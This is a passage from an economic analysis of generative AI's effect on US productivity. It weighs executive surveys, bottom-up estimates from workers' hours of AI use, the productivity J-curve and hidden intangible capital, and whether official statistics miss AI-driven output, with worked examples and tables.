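*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from the same months, found a much smaller gain. It covered executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives the average boost as 0.29 percent. If that average counts the unaffected firms as zeros, the gain across all firms was about 0.1 percent a year, and the firms that noticed an effect had an average net gain of 2 to 3 percent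 over the three years.

The two surveys' forecasts also differ. American executives in the larger survey expected a gain of 2.25 percent over three years, or 0.75 percent a year, which is less than half of what the finance executives expected for 2026. Neither group can easily tell how much AI contributes, because executives see sales and payroll but have to guess what both would have been without it.

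Companies also talk about AI more when they explain productivity gains to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). These statements are weaker evidence than a confidential survey, because companies have a reason to mention AI if enthusiasm about it raises their share price.

### Adding up the hours

Workers know better than executives how they spend their time. Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues regularly ask Americans whether they use generative AI at work and for how long. Their results allow a simple estimate from the bottom up:

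gain in output per hour = share of work hours using AI × time saved per hour of use × share of saved time turned into output

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 41 percent of workers in Bick's survey used generative AI in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But people used it in only 5.7 percent of all work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. A review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. At those rates, a person using AI for an hour does work that would take 69 to 78 minutes without it, saving 9 to 18 minutes.

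The last term is the least certain. If a worker who finishes early starts another task, output rises. If a worker paid by the hour leaves early, recorded hours fall. Measured productivity rises in both cases. If a salaried worker spends the spare minutes chatting, output and recorded hours stay the same, so measured productivity does not change.

| | Time saved per hour of use | All saved time turned into output | Half of it |
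|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in use, late 2024 to mid-2025 (1.6% of hours) | 15% | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| | 30% | 0.48% | 0.24% |
| All use in mid-2025 (5.7% of hours) | 15% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| | 30% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The top half of the table, which assumes that all saved time becomes output, reproduces The Economist's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. The rise in hours is the right input because only new use adds to growth.

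The Economist calls its own estimate "almost certainly too generous", because some workers waste the time they save and others spend it correcting poor AI output. The studies also took place in workplaces where someone expected AI to be useful. For these reasons, the column for half the saved time looks more realistic.

Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. The rise of 1.6 points took less than a year, so a full year at that pace would add more. The estimate also leaves out improvements in the models. If the time saved per hour of use rose from 20 to 25 percent, the 5.7 percent of hours in which people already used AI would yield another 0.3 percent. Heavy users tend to have well-paid jobs, so an hour of their time is worth more than an average hour. Surveys of hours will become less informative as AI agents do more work unattended, because workers' hours don't include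 the time an agent spends on a task overnight.

Surveys and calculations based on hours saved suggest that AI added between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points to American productivity growth in 2025. Growth that year was about 0.8 points above its 2007–19 average. AI could have contributed much of that excess or very little, but the estimates that would make it the main cause hold only if nearly all the saved time became output, or if executives' guesses about revenue are right.

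The bottom half of the table gives the total gain since generative AI appeared. If half the saved time becomes output, the total is 0.4 to 0.9 percent, a range that includes Furman's July estimate of about half a percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that people used AI for only 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, a quarter of Bick's figure for the share of hours a year earlier. Part of the gap may arise because someone who uses a chatbot during an hour of work still does much of that hour's work unaided.

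### Why a large saving on a task becomes a small one for the firm

In controlled experiments, AI often makes people 15 to 40 percent faster. A 1 percent gain in a firm's accounts can be consistent with that.

Suppose a programmer spends 30 percent of her week writing code, and AI cuts that time by 40 percent. Meetings, planning and fixing old systems take as long as before, so she saves 12 percent of her week. If programmers work a quarter of the firm's hours, the firm saves 3 percent of its hours. The colleagues who test and approve new code are no faster, so some of it waits. If half of the freed time leads to finished work, the firm's output rises by 1.5 percent. Subscriptions and training might cost the equivalent of half a percent of output, which leaves a net gain of 1 percent.

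Soto and colleagues give bottlenecks and adjustment costs as the main reasons why gains on individual tasks don't produce equally large gains overall. They also note that most experiments cover work such as programming and customer support, and provide little evidence about construction or transport. Subscription fees are a different kind of loss, because the money a firm spends is revenue for an AI company and still counts in US output if that company is American.

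Each of these losses can shrink. The firm can hire more testers, or use AI to test the code as well, so that more of the original saving reaches its customers. The Economist therefore looks for firms that have reorganised production around AI, and finds few. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, though this is only weak evidence of how deeply their staff use it.

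### What should move first

Soto and colleagues propose a set of public indicators for judging whether AI's effect is becoming large. They expect AI systems to become more capable and cheaper first, then firms to invest in the technology and adopt it, and productivity and jobs to change last.

The early indicators have moved a long way. Soto and colleagues measure capability by the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In July they thought systems could reach tasks that take a full working week within years. METR, which created the measure, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach 40-hour tasks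 in about two months, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. Investment is also still growing. JRJ reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by large cloud companies and newer AI-focused ones will rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027.

| Indicator | What would point to a large effect | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | Continued doubling, including outside software | Doubling every few months, mostly in software tasks |
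| Cost of computing | A steady fall relative to the cost of labour | Chips much cheaper for the same performance, but memory prices rising |
| Spending on data centres and servers | Productivity gains that follow the investment | Spending growing fast, with no clear gains yet |
| Firms using AI | Wider use together with more intensive use | About 20% in the Census survey and rising, but most use is light |
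| Productivity gap between high- and low-exposure sectors | A widening gap | Largely unchanged as of July |
| Hiring and unemployment in exposed jobs | A lasting change that spreads beyond the youngest workers | Weaker hiring of young workers, little effect on total employment |

The indicators near the top of the table can rise without any later gain in productivity. Spending, for example, can far exceed demand, as it did with optical fibre in the late 1990s. A sharp fall in data centre spending would be informative, but it could mean that investors had lost confidence, that credit had become expensive, or that companies already had the computing power they needed.

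The evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment is suggestive but disputed. Carollo and colleagues cite a study in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to older colleagues and to people in less exposed jobs. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. By contrast, Highfill and Samuels found that in AI-intensive industries, employment of under-25s grew faster in 2022–23 than that of workers aged 25 to 44. Both results may be correct, because Highfill and Samuels use data that end earlier and cover whole industries, including receptionists as well as programmers. Even a clear fall in hiring would show only that firms needed fewer beginners, without measuring how much more they produced.

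The share of work hours in which people use AI would be a useful addition to the list, because the bottom-up sum gives a threshold for how fast it must rise. If AI saves 30 percent of the time in those hours and half of the saved time becomes output, the share would have to rise by nearly 7 points every year for AI to add a full point a year to productivity growth. In Bick's surveys it was rising by perhaps 2 or 3 points a year. The threshold would be lower if AI saved more time per hour of use, or if work were redesigned so that more of the saved time became output.

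Among the official figures, the most direct test is the gap in productivity growth between the sectors highly exposed to AI and the rest. If the highly exposed sectors made up a third of the economy and accounted for all of a one-point rise in national annual productivity growth, their own growth would rise by three points relative to the rest. Industry data are noisy, and the gap could widen for other reasons, as it did in 2022–23 when the less exposed industries stalled. If the gap widened because the highly exposed sectors sped up, and it lasted two or three years, it would be much harder to explain without AI.

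## Allowing for output the statistics miss

The gap between heavy and light users of AI could also stay narrow because statisticians do not count everything the heavy users produce. A company that spends a year retraining its staff and redesigning its work creates something valuable but does not sell it, so little of it enters GDP. Official figures could therefore understate AI's effect, though they could also overstate it, because uncounted past work can make present growth look faster than it is.

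### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes a firm that moves its customers to online ordering. While its staff build the software and teach customers to use it, they make fewer goods for sale. The firm gains new skills and routines, which are intangible capital, but its accounts show only that the same staff produced less. When the firm starts to benefit from the new system, its accounts show staff and machines suddenly producing more.

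Suppose a firm uses 100,000 hours of work a year, and each hour spent on production brings in $50 of sales. For three years it diverts some of those hours to introducing AI. Suppose this work is also valued at $50 an hour, and every $100 of it adds $20 to annual sales from the following year on.

| Year | Hours spent introducing AI | Sales per hour worked | Growth | Output per hour, counting the new assets | Growth |
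|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $50.00 | – | $50.00 | – |
| 1 | 5% | $47.50 | −5.0% | $50.00 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10% | $45.50 | −4.2% | $50.50 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5% | $49.00 | 7.7% | $51.50 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0% | $52.00 | 6.1% | $52.00 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0% | $52.00 | 0.0% | $52.00 | 0.0% |

The official measure, sales per hour, ends at the right level but shows a slump and then a boom instead of a slow rise. Growth accounting also wrongly attributes the gain to TFP. The extra $2 an hour is the return on $1 million of training and redesign, but the accounts leave out that capital.

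In a whole economy firms adopt at different times, so the dip is shallower and longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error, which in words is

missed TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of capital)

If software spending is 2 percent of output and each dollar of it comes with $2 of hidden investment, official TFP growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points, when software spending grows by 12 percent a year and capital by 2 percent. The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate, however much hidden capital firms own. If software spending grows more slowly than capital, official TFP growth is too high.

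### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer unrecorded investment from companies' market values. In their data on American listed firms, a dollar of ordinary assets is associated with about a dollar of market value, while a dollar of accumulated research spending is associated with $1.85 to $2.98. They treat the excess over a dollar as the value of the intangible assets that accompany research. Research still causes little error in measured TFP growth, because companies have raised research spending steadily for decades.

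Software and hardware matter more. In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that correcting for the intangibles tied to them would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. Over the roughly fifty years their data cover, that would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020. It finds that official US TFP growth was up to 1.4 points a year too low because of software, twice the largest error that the earlier study found for those years. Adding research and organisational capital raises the largest error to 1.6 points, in 2019. The errors in France, Germany and Japan are small. Only Britain shows the later overshoot clearly, in the figures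 for organisational capital after 2018.

These peaks are less reliable than they look. Bounfour and colleagues lacked data on each firm's software spending, so they estimated it from the industry average. Their method also assumes that investors value companies correctly. If a software company's shares are expensive because it faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, the method will overstate its intangible capital.

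### An early dip in American factories

The best direct evidence on AI comes from manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8 percent of which used some AI in 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) links two such surveys to the plants' results. After allowing for many other differences, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP. With a second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, the estimated loss is about 44 percent for plants on the margin of adopting. That figure is hard to take literally, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical.

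Plants that survived the early losses did better afterwards. Among younger ones, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2021. Older plants had the largest losses, about half of which came from abandoning management routines that had worked well.

This J-curve is mostly of a different kind from the one in the table. McElheran and colleagues found half-finished goods piling up, more spending on robots and fewer workers, and they conclude that the plants really were less productive for a time. Statisticians correcting the accounts could add back the value of new skills, but not goods that a disrupted factory never made. The study also covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that inspect products.

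Generative AI may cause a smaller dip, since many firms already have the data and cloud services it needs, as the National Academies point out. But few firms have redesigned their work, so much of the hidden investment may be still to come. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) describes a test that could detect an early dip among Canadian firms after 2022, but has so far run it only on artificial data.

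### Free services, prices and poor work

Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday or learn a language gains something that GDP leaves out. GDP values what people buy at the price they pay, and it has never included the benefit they get beyond that price or most of the unpaid work they do at home. AI can also lower GDP. If a household stops paying an accountant $300 and does its taxes with a $20 AI subscription, recorded output falls by $280. The accountant's hours fall too, so output per hour may hardly change. Counting these benefits requires a separate measure of welfare, and Brynjolfsson has proposed one, GDP-B, based on what goods are worth to consumers.

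Errors in price indexes affect measured productivity. If an AI company keeps charging $20 a month while its system becomes able to do 50 percent more, and the price index shows no change, statisticians miss the improvement. Measurement is also harder because the American national accounts have no separate line for AI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*.

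But the error affects measured national productivity only when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreigner, or when a firm buys software as an investment. If a law firm buys an AI subscription as a running cost, statisticians understate both the AI company's output and the law firm's inputs. Productivity then looks too low in the AI industry and too high in legal services, but the two errors cancel in GDP. Underestimating the quality of imported servers also leaves GDP correct, because it lowers recorded investment and imports by the same amount. It does make the measured capital stock too small, though, and therefore TFP growth too high.

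Poor work can cause the opposite error, making measured growth too high. An agency might use AI to write a report in half the time, but the report might be worth 20 percent less to the client. If the price stays the same and nobody adjusts for quality, the agency's measured productivity doubles, while its true productivity rises by only 60 percent (0.8 / 0.5). If the client is a business whose staff spend hours correcting the report, their lost time brings measured national productivity closer to its true level. There is no such correction when the client is a household. If affected household services made up 5 percent of output, an unnoticed 10 percent fall in their quality within a year would overstate growth by half a percentage point.

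### The debate over the slowdown after 2004

When productivity growth fell in the mid-2000s, just as smartphones and social networks were spreading, some economists made a similar argument, suggesting that the slowdown was largely an illusion.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that correcting for underestimated improvements in computer hardware makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. Statisticians were already underestimating these improvements during the boom of 1995–2004, and the error distorted figures for American output less once production had moved abroad. Correcting it therefore raises growth more in the boom than afterwards.

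Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The most generous estimate of what the internet was worth to its users was less than a third of that. Productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years to account for the missing output. Across about 30 countries, the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country made or used.

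Syverson also helped develop the J-curve. The two positions are compatible because his tests concern products that are free or whose prices statisticians misjudge, whereas the J-curve concerns investment that firms never sell.

Any of these errors, if it stays the same from year to year, changes the measured rate of growth but not the date or size of a shift. The cases below apply illustrative errors to official growth of 1.5 percent in 2007–19 and 2.4 percent now.

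| Growth missed in 2007–19 (points a year) | Growth missed now | True growth then (%) | True growth now (%) | True acceleration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

If American firms built a great deal of uncounted capital around software in the 2010s, part of the growth since then may be the return on it. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that earlier digital investment in services has driven the recent acceleration. If so, the J-curve is a reason to credit AI with less of the recent growth.

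### Turning 2.4 percent into 4 percent

For true growth to be 4 percent when the official figure is 2.4, hidden output would have to rise in a single year by 1.04 / 1.024 − 1, or about 1.6 percent of recorded output. Furman's figures for data centre spending imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion, of which the nonfarm business sector produces about $25.5 trillion. The rise in hidden output would then be roughly $400 billion, almost half of annual American spending on data centres and their equipment. To keep true growth at 4 percent, hidden output would have to rise by a slightly larger amount every year, and after five years it would equal 8 percent of recorded output, or about $2.3 trillion.

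Hidden investment on this scale is possible. Above-trend spending on data centres and their equipment has been rising by nearly 0.6 percent of GDP a year, so each extra dollar would have to be accompanied by roughly $2 of uncounted training and redesign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, though with a wide margin of error.

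Hours are a tighter constraint. At average productivity, $400 billion of hidden output would take 37 minutes of every worker's 40-hour week, and after five years it would take three hours. The surveys of AI use imply that AI was saving between 0.9 and 1.7 percent of work hours by mid-2025. Putting all of that time into training and redesign would have covered roughly one year of the required increase. Firms could have diverted other hours too, but total hours have hardly grown, so the staff still producing recorded output would have needed some other large productivity gain to keep it rising. A more realistic guess is that workers put the half of their newly saved time that did not become ordinary output into redesign, which would have added 0.1 or 0.2 points to growth between late 2024 and mid-2025.

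Profits and wages also suggest that hidden investment is not surging across the economy. A firm pays the people who redesign its work before it has anything extra to sell, so a surge in hidden investment should reduce profits and raise wages relative to recorded output. Profits did fall at the factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, but in the country as a whole, labour's share of nonfarm business output is the lowest on record. A fall in workers' bargaining power could mask the effect, but it would have to be large.

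If firms had sold the missing output, the revenue would have become somebody's income, so wages, profits and tax receipts would grow faster than recorded output. Tax receipts are especially useful because the government collects them without estimating GDP, although changes in tax law and share prices also affect them. Syverson applied this test to the earlier slowdown. He found that recorded incomes had exceeded recorded output by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP since 2004, but that the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom. It came from unusually high profits, with no sign of extra pay for workers making products that firms gave away.

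Statisticians cannot detect an error in a price index from incomes and tax receipts, because the error does not change the amount of money earned or taxed. The size of the affected market limits how much growth such an error can hide. If AI and software sold to final buyers made up 5 percent of output, statisticians would have to underestimate their real growth by about 32 percentage points a year to hide 1.6 points of overall growth. At 1 percent of output, they would have to underestimate it by 160 points. AI has improved fast enough to make large errors possible in a small market, but most of what firms buy as a running cost cancels out when total output is calculated.

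None of these checks can detect free services, so the only limit on how much missing output they could explain is how much they could plausibly be worth. Syverson's most generous estimate for the internet is less than half a percent of GDP for each year after 2004. The missing $400 billion is about 1.2 percent of GDP, so free AI would have to add value more than twice as fast. If 150 million Americans used it at home, each would have to gain about $2,700 in the first year beyond what they paid, and a further gain of similar size would be needed the next year. This would greatly improve their welfare, but it would not raise the output per hour of American business.
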